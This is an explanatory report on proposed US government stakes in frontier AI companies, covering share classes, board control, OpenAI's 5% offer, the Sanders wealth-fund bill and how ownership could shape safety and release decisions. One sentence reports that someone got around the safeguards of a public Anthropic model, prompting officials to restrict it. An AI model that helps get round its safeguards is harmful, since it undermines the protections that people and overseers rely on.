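# State co-ownership of frontier AI companies and its effect on openness, safety and model releases

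## What is state co-ownership of an AI company?

State co-ownership of an AI company means that a government holds shares or governance rights in a company that also has private owners. This report covers frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, the idea became a practical policy question in 2026, when OpenAI discussed giving the federal government 5% of the company, a Senate bill proposed taking 50%, and the president said he might take stakes. No large American AI developer is known to have the US government as a shareholder yet, so most of the evidence on what such a shareholder would do comes from other countries and industries.

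Foreign states already own small stakes in AI companies. By March 2026 the Qatar Investment Authority was one of Anthropic's smaller investors, according to jeanne-s (2026), a blogger who pieced together the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic from public information. The Authority is a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds shares and other assets for the public. It has no seat on Anthropic's board. Much of the argument about state stakes depends on this difference between owning part of a company and having a say in it.

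### Owner, regulator, customer, funder

A government can deal with an AI company in four roles, and it often plays several of them at once.

As a regulator, a state makes rules and punishes those who break them. In 2023, for example, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of powerful models to hand over their safety-test results, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* As a customer, a state buys the product and can take its money elsewhere. The Pentagon was a customer in early 2026, when it fell out with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let its product be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. As a funder, a state gives grants, loans or computing time, usually with conditions, but doesn't get a part of the company as an owner does.

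A state that co-owns an AI company can raise a matter privately with that one company, whereas a regulator normally has to cite a legal power, and a court can review how it uses that power. The state keeps its rights as an owner for as long as it holds its shares.

A government that both owns part of an AI company and regulates it faces an owner-regulator conflict, because it profits from a company whose conduct it also polices. Suppose a government owns 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion. If its safety agency delays a model and the share price drops by 5%, the government's stake loses $5 billion in value on paper.

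A state can also gain some of an investor's influence through its regulatory powers. OpenAI began as a charity, and American states supervise charities through their attorneys general. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California used that power to get terms that a large investor might have bargained for, though neither state bought a share. jeanne-s lists regular meetings with OpenAI's leadership, 21 days' notice of major changes to the nonprofit parent's rights, and the power to hire experts at OpenAI's expense.

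### What an owner gets

Ownership can carry five kinds of right:

- A claim on profits, through dividends and through any rise in the value of the shares.
- Votes at shareholder meetings, which elect directors and settle some large questions.
- Board seats. A board member whom the state chooses as a shareholder is a government director.
- Vetoes. A golden share is a special share that lets a government block listed decisions, whatever fraction of the company it owns.
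- Information, such as accounts or advance notice of a major decision.

A company can sell or give away these rights separately. A government has a passive stake when it owns shares but has no board seats and makes little or no independent use of its votes.

Suppose an AI company pays out $10 billion in profit. Government A owns 20% of the company in non-voting shares, so it receives $2 billion. Government B owns 5% and receives $500 million, but it also holds a golden share that lets it veto any publication of model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. If the directors decide to put their newest model's weights online, only B can stop them, despite its smaller stake. B cannot use the veto to make the company test more, publish more or replace its chief executive.

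Anthropic's stock-market listing separates the same rights on a very large scale, with no government involved. The company began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describe its five classes of share.

| Share class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Voting power |
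|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | Yes | One vote per share |
| N | Strategic business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes most directors |
| F | The seven co-founders' joint company (one share) | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few special matters |

Amazon and Google each had a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Both get Class N shares, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so neither can vote on most questions. Anthropic's trust has a single share, which pays nothing but lets the trust pick most of the board.

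A government that invested in this structure on ordinary terms would have little control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that all the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote. A government with 5% of those shares would have about 2.5% of that vote, and the founders could outvote it even if it owned them all. The percentage in a headline about a state stake therefore describes the government's financial interest, while its power depends on the terms attached to the shares.

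### Who controls the leading developers

By default, a company's shareholders elect a board of directors, the board selects and oversees the chief executive, and the leadership team hires everyone else, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so far above the company's worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public square.

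OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened that duty by becoming public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Directors have wide discretion in striking that balance. jeanne-s explains that to win a case over the purpose, a shareholder would have to show that the directors had effectively abandoned it or had made a trade-off that no rational person would make. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the company, or $2 million worth of stock, can bring such a case, and they have strong financial reasons not to. A government with 5% would clear the threshold and might care less about the share price. The right to sue is probably one of the few ways a government could influence the company with even a passive stake.

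A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. As of March 2026 the Foundation owned 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, but it appoints the entire board. It does so under an agreement with California's attorney general, which the law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg discuss in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). The directors must put the mission ahead of profit in safety and security decisions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release even if the company considers the model safe. A golden share over releases would give a government a similar power.

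It is less certain that anyone could use that power against the company's investors. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reversed its decision within days under pressure from investors and employees. jeanne-s concludes that the Foundation would struggle to enforce a decision that seriously hurt investors. One episode under an older structure is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it is the only real public test of OpenAI's governance so far.

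**Anthropic.** The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), describes the trust's purpose as bringing in experts who would, over time, gain the power to elect a majority of the board. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, and other shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Reports of the listing usually simplify this, saying that the trust now elects four of seven directors.

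So the trust's majority depends on a seat it cannot fill alone. Its position looks weaker than before the listing, when it had four seats outright, one of them vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The comparison is inexact because an unpublished voting agreement may already have constrained the trust's choices.

The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. In its listing documents, Anthropic denied the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and thezvi reads the new share structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The founders could also lose their 50.1%. If fewer than three of them remain in their joint company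 for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share lapses.

Law professors Eldar and Ørberg, writing in Bloomberg Government, think these designs push the two companies in different directions. The OpenAI Foundation gets richer when OpenAI does and spends the money on charity, so it can defend a controversial contract as income for good causes. Anthropic's trust gets nothing from such a contract. A state that held ordinary shares would have the Foundation's incentives, while one that held a golden share with no claim on profits would have the trust's. But structure may explain less than Eldar and Ørberg suppose. jeanne-s looked for signs that the trust took part in Anthropic's decision to resist the Pentagon and found none. From outside, it looked like the decision of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

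Google and Meta build their AI models in units of much larger companies. Google DeepMind answers to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta's AI unit answers to Meta's board. Neither unit has outside shareholders of its own. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has super-voting shares, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. A government that wanted part of Google DeepMind would have to buy shares in all of Alphabet, including its advertising business, or negotiate special rights over the AI unit by contract.

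### Safety practice and release decisions

Safety practice is the testing, safeguards, security, and rules for stopping that a developer uses to find and reduce a model's dangers. Developers describe part of this practice in published safety frameworks, which they write themselves and can change. In a framework, the company names dangerous abilities, defines thresholds for them, and commits to stronger precautions once a model crosses one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself.

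A release decision is the choice of whether, when, to whom and in what form to make a model available. Many options lie between releasing a model to everyone and not releasing it at all. The Cairo Review reports that in 2026 Anthropic kept a model called Mythos from the general public because it was good at finding security flaws, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software.

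Executives normally make these decisions, on the advice of the staff who built and tested the model. At Anthropic, according to Popular AI, shareholders and the trust choose directors, directors supervise management, and executives and staff decide how to train and deploy the model. The board also has a safety and risk committee of two directors, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). OpenAI's committee can halt a release, which puts its board closer to individual release decisions. At other companies, a government director would usually sit one level above the people who approve a launch, and would have more influence over the choice of those people and the framework they follow than over any one model.

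### Three kinds of openness

People call an AI company open or closed as if there were one scale. There are at least three:

- publishing research, so that others can learn how the company's methods work;
- releasing open weights, so that anyone can download and run the trained model;
- disclosing safety information, such as test results, known flaws and incidents.

Each form of openness has different drawbacks. Published research helps competitors. A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses control of them, since it cannot recall copies or enforce safeguards on them. Safety disclosures can embarrass a company, and a detailed account of a flaw can help attackers exploit it.

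Open weights, published research and safety disclosure have different downsides for a company, so they can move in opposite directions. A company can release a model's weights while saying little about how it tested the model, or keep its weights and methods secret while publishing long safety reports. Anthropic did something like the latter with Mythos when it publicly described what the model could do to explain why it was not releasing it. A government shareholder worried about foreign rivals might likewise press for less published research and no open weights while asking for more safety testing. A claim that state ownership makes AI companies "more open" or "less open" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the kind of openness.

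State co-ownership can also inform the government without informing the public. A government with a board seat may learn a great deal about a model's dangers under a promise of confidentiality.

### Control without ownership

A state can gain much of this influence without owning any of the company. In soft nationalisation, the state increases its control through rules, contracts and pressure. The company keeps its private shareholders and its own board, but government officials gain a larger say in what it builds, whom it serves and when it launches products.

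The Cairo Review argues that this process is already under way in the United States and that authority over releases matters more than who owns the shares. Its best example is Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. In 2026, officials ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5 after concluding that someone had found a way around its safeguards. The federal government had no known stake in Anthropic at the time.

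## What ownership stakes have been proposed for American AI companies?

OpenAI's offer to give the government 5% of the company became public on 2 July 2026. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced that officials were lifting the restrictions on its newest models, and the White House was still deciding how widely OpenAI could release its next one. No other developer is known to have made such an offer, but officials and a senator had their own plans. Some would give the government little more than a share of the profits, while the largest would give it half the votes in every big AI company.

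| Proposal | Size | Votes and board seats | How the state gets the shares | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offer (July 2026) | 5% of each leading developer | No board seats; votes unsettled | Companies hand them over | Probably a new act of Congress |
| Trump administration's ideas for AI developers (June to October 2026) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Probably a new act of Congress |
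| Trump's idea for Nvidia (November 2026) | Undecided | Undecided | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sanders bill, S.4825 (June 2026) | 50% of every large AI company | Half the votes in every class of share, and as many seats as they can win | A tax, which companies pay in new shares | The bill itself |

### OpenAI's wealth fund and its 5% offer

Sam Altman first suggested to Trump in early 2025 that OpenAI hand over shares, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. In April 2026, OpenAI published a broader version of the idea in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. AI companies would supply part of the national fund's starting capital, and it would invest for the long term in AI firms and other businesses, according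 to Corsummit's *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four day work week*. The fund need not own any of OpenAI, since a company could contribute cash. Altman called the paper a starting point rather than a prescription, as The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reported.

Under the July offer, OpenAI would put 5% of its equity into a government vehicle, and the other leading developers would do the same. The Financial Times first reported the offer, citing two people who knew of the talks, and Ziady (2026) summarised the report for CNN in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. The model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth. OpenAI's 5% was worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors gave the company in March. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid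 Washington pressure*, names Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that might join. For Google and Meta, that would presumably mean 5% of the whole parent company.

OpenAI's contribution of $42.6 billion would be a large sum for the government, but an annual payout of 5% of the fund's value would give each American only about $6 a year from it.

It is unclear from the reports whether the government's shares would carry votes. Altman's earlier suggestions for public equity did not include board positions, according to Chivers (2026) in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, so the stake would most likely be passive or close to it. In Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, a person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic described the offer as a political move to win favour with the administration.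 The timing is consistent with that motive, but Altman had been making the same pitch for over a year, since before the government began delaying model releases.

### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has published ideas for sharing AI's wealth but is not known to have offered anyone in government a stake. A policy framework it released in June 2026 raised the possibility of sovereign wealth funds and "universal pre-distributive capital accounts". These accounts would give people investments in advance, so that they own part of the growth as it happens instead of waiting for the government to tax it and pass on the money. People whose jobs are exposed to AI would get priority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed a basic income funded by taxes on AI firms, as Chivers notes. That would give the government revenue but no shares.

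Anthropic may have gone further than OpenAI by suggesting that public ownership should influence AI companies. The Sanders bill quotes it as proposing a sovereign wealth fund to "shape the sector's behavior" as well as to spread wealth. A fund can hardly influence a company without using its votes or choosing which companies to invest in. But Sanders picked the quotation to show that the industry supported the bill, and a line in a policy paper is a much weaker commitment than an offer of shares.

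Anthropic seems to have stayed out of the talks. NOTUS reported in June that the company had not yet discussed the idea. A source told Reuters the same in July, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, and both Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake.

### What the administration has considered

Trump publicly took up the idea in early June 2026, saying that government stakes in the big AI companies would be "a beautiful thing". Supporters in the industry had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

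Trump's cabinet had not agreed on who should own the shares. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. A wealth fund would make the government a shareholder, with whatever votes the shares carried. Under Bessent's plan, millions of families would own the shares, and the government might have no say in the companies. Lutnick's plan also had a problem, because the administration had dropped an earlier plan for a sovereign wealth fund in 2025 amid worries about the national debt.

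Few others were keen on the idea. Executives at Microsoft and Meta received it coldly, and Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator, called it a "head-scratcher". The president of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, was also sceptical.

It is also unclear how the government would get the shares. By late 2026 the administration had taken stakes in 41 companies without asking Congress, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest, about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, came mostly from converting grants Congress had already approved for chip factories. AI developers have no comparable grants to convert, so Axios expects a deal with them to need a new law.

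Buying the shares would be expensive. Anthropic was valued at about $2 trillion when it listed, so 5% of the company would cost about $100 billion at that price. By February 2026, the government had committed about $10 billion to all its company stakes combined. The shares also wouldn't bring in much cash soon. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that he expected no normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time.

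Trump was still undecided by the autumn. In an interview that TIME published on 1 October, he said he would not nationalise the leading developers. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He gave no size, terms or date for a stake.

Trump's most recent remarks concern Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use. On 23 November 2026 he told CNBC that he would have "loved" to take a stake but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. A day later he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late", according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. The White House had not raised the idea with Nvidia by 1 December. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that the company,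 like the AI developers, has no grants for the government to convert into shares.

A company that needs something from the president may be vulnerable to pressure even if the government has no legal route to a stake. Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November and reinstated him within two weeks, after the White House intervened. Primack (2026) argues in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* that Trump now has leverage over Huang, and cites newly unsealed papers suggesting that Intel's board felt it had little choice about its own deal. An AI developer waiting for permission to release a model could be in a similar position.

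### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* as S.4825 on 18 June 2026. It would make the federal government half-owner of every large AI company in the country. His office based its estimate of the shares' value on the companies' valuations at the time (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

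The U.S. Senate text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or "AI services". It defines AI services as developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (individual computer calculations). The Treasury would adjust the 10²⁵ threshold every year as training methods became more efficient. This threshold applies only to AI services, so the bill would cover Nvidia for its chips even if Nvidia had never trained a model.

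The government would get half of each company through a one-time tax paid in new shares. For example, a company with 100 shares would create 100 more and give them to the government. An investor with 10 shares would still have all 10, but they would make up 5% of the company instead of 10%. Each share would be worth about half as much as before, because the company would receive no money for the new shares. Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI would likewise fall to 13.5%. If the government took a 5% stake this way, the company with 100 shares would issue only about 5.3 new ones, and the investor's stake would fall from 10% to 9.5%.

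The tax would also apply to later share issues. If the company gave its staff 10 new shares, it would have to give the government 10 too. This would keep the government's stake at half and dilute everyone else about twice as fast. AI companies pay their employees heavily in shares, so the rule would affect them every year. A company that underpaid the tax would owe enough shares to raise the government's stake to 60%.

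With exactly 50% of the votes, the government could block anything that needs a majority, because the other shareholders together would also have only 50%. For the same reason, it could not win a vote if every other shareholder opposed it. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, mergers and changes to a company's charter need a majority of all votes, including those not cast.

On most other questions, Delaware's default rule counts only the shares that take part in the meeting. If the government has 100 shares, other people have 100, and 20 of the others' shares don't take part, the government has 100 of the 180 votes and wins alone. Directors are even easier to elect, because by default the candidates with the most votes win. In a company with many small shareholders, some of whom never vote, half the shares would usually be enough to choose the whole board.

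The government would receive half of each class of share, so a company could not pay the tax in non-voting stock. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders each draw their power from one special share, and the company would have to issue a second share of each kind to the government. If the new shares carried the same rights as the old ones, the trust and the government would each have one vote on the trust's three directors, and neither could replace a director without the other's agreement. The founders' 50.1% would drop to 25.05%. The government would have the other 25.05% plus half of the public shareholders' 49.9%, for a total of 50%.

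The effect on OpenAI is harder to predict. The bill gives the government only the rights that come with shares. If the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint the board belongs to a class of shares, the government would get half of that power. If OpenAI's charter instead gives the power to the Foundation by name, the government might own half of the company and be unable to appoint any directors.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the shares and vote them. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing from lists supplied by the leaders of Congress. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for the chair, a labour representative, an AI expert and a national security or public safety representative. The Speaker of the House would supply those for the vice-chair, an experienced fund manager and a privacy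 expert. The bill sets no minimum length for a list, so a leader could submit a single name. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party.

Commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. American courts have become less willing to accept such limits on the president's power to dismiss officials, so this protection might not survive a lawsuit. Commissioners could not own any part of an AI company, have worked for one in the previous two years, or join one for five years after leaving.

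**Government directors.** The commission would have to put as many of its own representatives on each company's board as its votes allowed. These government directors would pursue five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Directors who harm a company for the sake of such goals can normally be sued for breach of fiduciary duty, but the bill would let government directors put the five goals ahead of the company's financial interests without being held liable. This exemption also covers public benefit corporations, so a government director at OpenAI could favour worker welfare, for example, over the company's own mission. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, predicts in *An End to AI Competition* that government in the boardroom would slow innovation and deprive consumers of new products.

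**What the public would learn.** The commission would publish its votes at each company every three months. These records would show little about safety tests or model releases, because shareholders rarely vote on them. Those questions come up on the board. The text calls for a yearly report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company, but elsewhere it bars commissioners from serving on those boards, so as written the report would cover nobody. Even if Congress corrected it to cover the government's directors, the report would leave out material information that the company had not made public, which would probably include most facts about an unreleased model.

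The government would own half of OpenAI and half of its competitors, so the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in a way that coordinates how rival companies compete. This would stop the commission from fixing prices across the industry, but it might also stop it from slowing the industry down. When he introduced the bill, Sanders said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", but a company that delays a model alone may lose customers to a rival. If the commission asked every developer to wait three months for the same safety test, a court could well decide that it was coordinating competitors.

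The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, would require every AI company to separate from any other line of business within 90 days, which is a very short time for such changes. Google would have to split its AI work from its search and advertising business, even though it uses AI throughout both. An AI company also could not belong to a firm in another line of business or share a director with one. Read literally, these rules would force Microsoft to sell its stake in OpenAI or move it into a separate AI company, and would bar anyone from sitting on the boards of both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation.

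Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's value each year, less the fund's running costs. On $7 trillion that is about $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per American, which matches the payment that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes. But the fund would own shares, and most AI developers pay no dividends, so the commission would have to use its votes to demand dividends or sell shares to raise the cash. If it sold shares, the government would fall below 50% and lose its power to block decisions by itself.

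A large government shareholder may also want to rescue a failing company, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* warned before the bill appeared. The bill bars the fund from paying for a bailout, but Congress could still pay for one with other public money.

The bill does not cover publishing research, releasing model weights, testing models for dangers or deciding when to release them. Public safety is one of the directors' five goals, but the bill neither defines it nor ranks it against the others. A government director could cite public safety to push for longer testing, or financial solvency to push for an earlier launch, and both would be consistent with the bill. The effect on safety and openness would therefore depend on who the directors were and what the commission asked of them.

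### The bill's prospects

In June 2026 Sanders's bill, S.4825, was unlikely to become law because Republicans controlled Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund, tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Democrats won control in the November midterm elections and will take over in January 2027. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

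The new majority improves the bill's chances only slightly. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He told TIME that regulation could put AI companies out of business, so he is unlikely to sign a law that breaks up Google and gives half of it to a commission he doesn't control. Many Democrats are also more interested in investigating the stakes the government already has. Some have asked for documents on its deals with mining companies, and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News he expects the new Congress to examine the stakes closely.

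A small fund without board seats is more likely to be created, since Trump and Altman have both spoken in favour of one. It would probably still need a vote in Congress, where Democrats are already asking what stops the government from favouring companies it holds stakes in.

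## How could a stake or a board seat change a company's decisions?

Executives, not shareholders, decide when an AI company releases a model and how long it tests it first, so a government that owns shares has to influence those decisions indirectly. It can block a decision, help choose the executives, learn about problems early, or control money that the company needs. It can also make requests that the company may find hard to refuse.

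### Votes and vetoes

A 5% voting stake would rarely change anything at OpenAI, where the nonprofit Foundation appoints the whole board. Even the 50% stake in the Sanders bill, S.4825, would influence decisions mainly through the directors it elected. A government with ordinary votes could support a shareholder resolution requesting, for example, a yearly report on safety spending, but most such resolutions in the United States are advisory, so a board can ignore them.

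A veto is stronger, and it can influence a company even if the government never uses it. Suppose a government can block a company from publishing model weights but has no right to order more safety tests. It can offer to approve publication in exchange for two more months of testing, and the company then has to decide whether publishing is worth the delay. This gives the government no leverage over a company that never wanted to publish weights. But every developer needs to release models to earn money, so a government with a veto over releases could bargain for almost anything else it wanted, including a bigger safety budget or limits on what researchers publish.

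Vetoes favour leaving things as they are, so they work better for delaying a launch than for hurrying one. A veto over changes to the safety framework would stop executives from weakening the rules, but would also slow them down when a rule needed fixing. Safety spending is the hardest thing to control with a veto, because a company can let its testing fall behind by keeping the budget flat while its models improve, which leaves the government no decision to veto.

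### Directors and executives

The chief executive sets the safety budget, the publication policy and the launch schedule, so a government with enough allies on the board could change all three by replacing the chief executive. Fiduciary duty would normally limit what the directors it appointed could do, though less so at public benefit corporations such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Executives seem to take the threat of government directors seriously. During and after the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury put about $205 billion into 707 banks, mostly by buying preferred stock, which pays a regular dividend but usually carries no votes. If a bank missed six quarterly dividends, the Treasury could appoint up to two voting directors. *The Carrot and the Stick* (Pezone, 2023) summarises a study of how many payments the banks missed. Quarters in which a bank had missed five payments were only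 3.4% rarer than quarters in which a bank had missed four, but quarters with six missed payments were 24% rarer than quarters with five. Apparently many banks paid the dividend when missing it would have allowed the government to appoint directors.

Two later events fit that reading. Citigroup had overhauled its board in exchange for Treasury help, and in October 2012 its chairman forced out the chief executive, Vikram Pandit. Other banks then began leaving the programme faster. In 2013 the Treasury announced that it would stop appointing directors, and banks that had missed fewer than six payments let their capital cushions shrink.

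Only 16 of the 162 banks that became eligible got a Treasury director. Compared with similar banks, those 16 saw their profits improve, fewer of their loans go bad, and their chief executives' pay fall. Pezone does not claim that the directors caused these changes, because the Treasury chose where to send them. It gave priority to banks in which it had invested at least $25 million, according to Banking Exchange.

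The bankers knew they could keep government directors off their boards by paying the dividend. There is no equally simple test for safety at an AI company. Executives who feared a government director, or their own dismissal, would probably do whatever officials noticed and rewarded. That might mean longer testing under one president, and faster launches and fewer published papers under the next.

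### What the board knows

Directors see internal papers that outsiders don't. A government director at an AI company could learn about a failed safety test, a planned launch or a cut to the safety team in time to act.

A government director might not be able to share what they learn on the board, because directors usually have to keep company business confidential. The terms of the stake would decide whether the director could brief a safety agency. If so, officials could ask for more tests before a launch instead of reacting afterwards. The director could also press the company to warn customers about a flaw, or object to publishing a research paper on the grounds that it would help foreign competitors.

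Executives would expect all this, and some would put less in writing. A safety researcher who knows that officials will read a report on a model's flaws may write a vaguer one. Saigon National Bank in California showed a similar reluctance, on a small scale, during the bank programme. It had missed all 17 of its dividend payments to the Treasury but declined to let a Treasury observer attend its board meetings, Banking Exchange reported.

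### Money the company depends on

A government that finances a company can threaten to withdraw the money. OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake would not directly create that dependence, since the company would be giving the shares away. But Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, still thinks the offer is about money. He argues that OpenAI is losing money and had actually raised only about a third of the $122 billion it announced in its last funding round. With the government as its "chief salesperson", he argues, investors would expect OpenAI to win contracts and stay in business. His co-host, Rebecca Patterson, doubted this because she thought OpenAI had plenty of access to capital.

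If Mallaby is right, OpenAI would come to depend on appearing to have the government's support. A quarrel like Anthropic's with the Pentagon would then frighten investors as well as lose OpenAI a contract.

A state stake could raise or lower spending on safety. Cheaper capital could fund more testing, but a company that expects the government to rescue it has less reason to avoid risks (moral hazard). Government contracts would probably lead the company to do more secret work and publish less. They could also affect when it releases models, for example if it gave agencies a new model first or rushed out a version that officials wanted.

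### Requests that are hard to refuse

In August 2025, while the government was negotiating its stake in Intel, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would hold non-voting shares and had no intention of meddling in the business. Fortune (2025) reported that some analysts already wondered whether other companies would order more chips from Intel to please the president. Lutnick later called technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to include Intel when they next needed chips, according to a New York Times story that Mallaby describes on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast.

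Lutnick did not need any shares to make those calls. The administration also pressured Intel before it owned part of the company. In *How Lutnick is using government power to pressure private companies*, Swanson reports that the deal came together after Trump said Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, should resign over ties to Chinese companies. The stake mainly gave the government a financial reason to help Intel. By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400%, according to Axios.

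An official could just as easily ask an AI developer to hold back a paper, spend another month on testing, or launch before a Chinese competitor. The American Action Forum expects that private directors would also sometimes change their positions for fear of government retribution. The Forum opposes the Sanders bill, but its prediction is plausible because Intel's directors reportedly felt they had little choice about their own deal.

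### A model of hidden quality

Votes, board papers and phone calls matter most for things that outsiders can't check. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) modelled this problem in *The Proper Scope of Government* to ask whether governments should run services such as prisons themselves or hire private companies. A prison contract can set out many details but can hardly specify every situation in which a guard may use force, so the contractor can lower quality without breaking the contract.

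In the model, a manager can put effort into two things:

- **Cutting costs.** Effort e saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e).
- **Improving quality.** Effort i produces an improvement worth β(i), after subtracting what the improvement costs to provide.

Everything is measured in dollars, and each unit of effort costs the manager one dollar. The manager and the government can both see what happens to quality, but neither could prove it in court, so they can't write it into a contract. They can only bargain afterwards, and they split the gains from any bargain equally.

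Society does best if the manager keeps working on each task until one more dollar of effort brings one dollar of benefit. In symbols, c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1, where a prime marks the extra benefit or damage from a little more effort.

A private owner can cut costs without anyone's approval. The owner keeps the savings while the public suffers the damage, b, so the owner ignores b and cuts costs until c′(e) = 1. To get paid for better quality, the owner must negotiate with the government and keeps half the gain, so the owner invests in quality only until β′(i)/2 = 1. The owner therefore cuts costs too much and improves quality too little.

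A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change. The government counts the damage before it approves a saving, so the manager has to care about c − b. But the government can also replace the manager and still use part of the manager's ideas. The symbol λ stands for the fraction of the gain that would disappear with the manager. Only that fraction is open to bargaining, and the manager gets half of it:

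(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1.

A public manager therefore does too little of both.

The example uses c = 4√e, β = 4√i and λ = 1/2. Each dollar saved destroys 75 cents of quality in the heavy-damage case (b = 3√e) and 25 cents in the light-damage case (b = √e). The last column shows the total surplus, which is savings plus improvement, minus damage and effort.

| Owner and case | Savings | Damage | Improvement | Effort | Total surplus |
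|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, heavy damage | 8.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Public, heavy damage | 0.50 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 0.27 | 1.86 |
| Private, light damage | 8.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Public, light damage | 1.50 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 0.39 | 2.73 |

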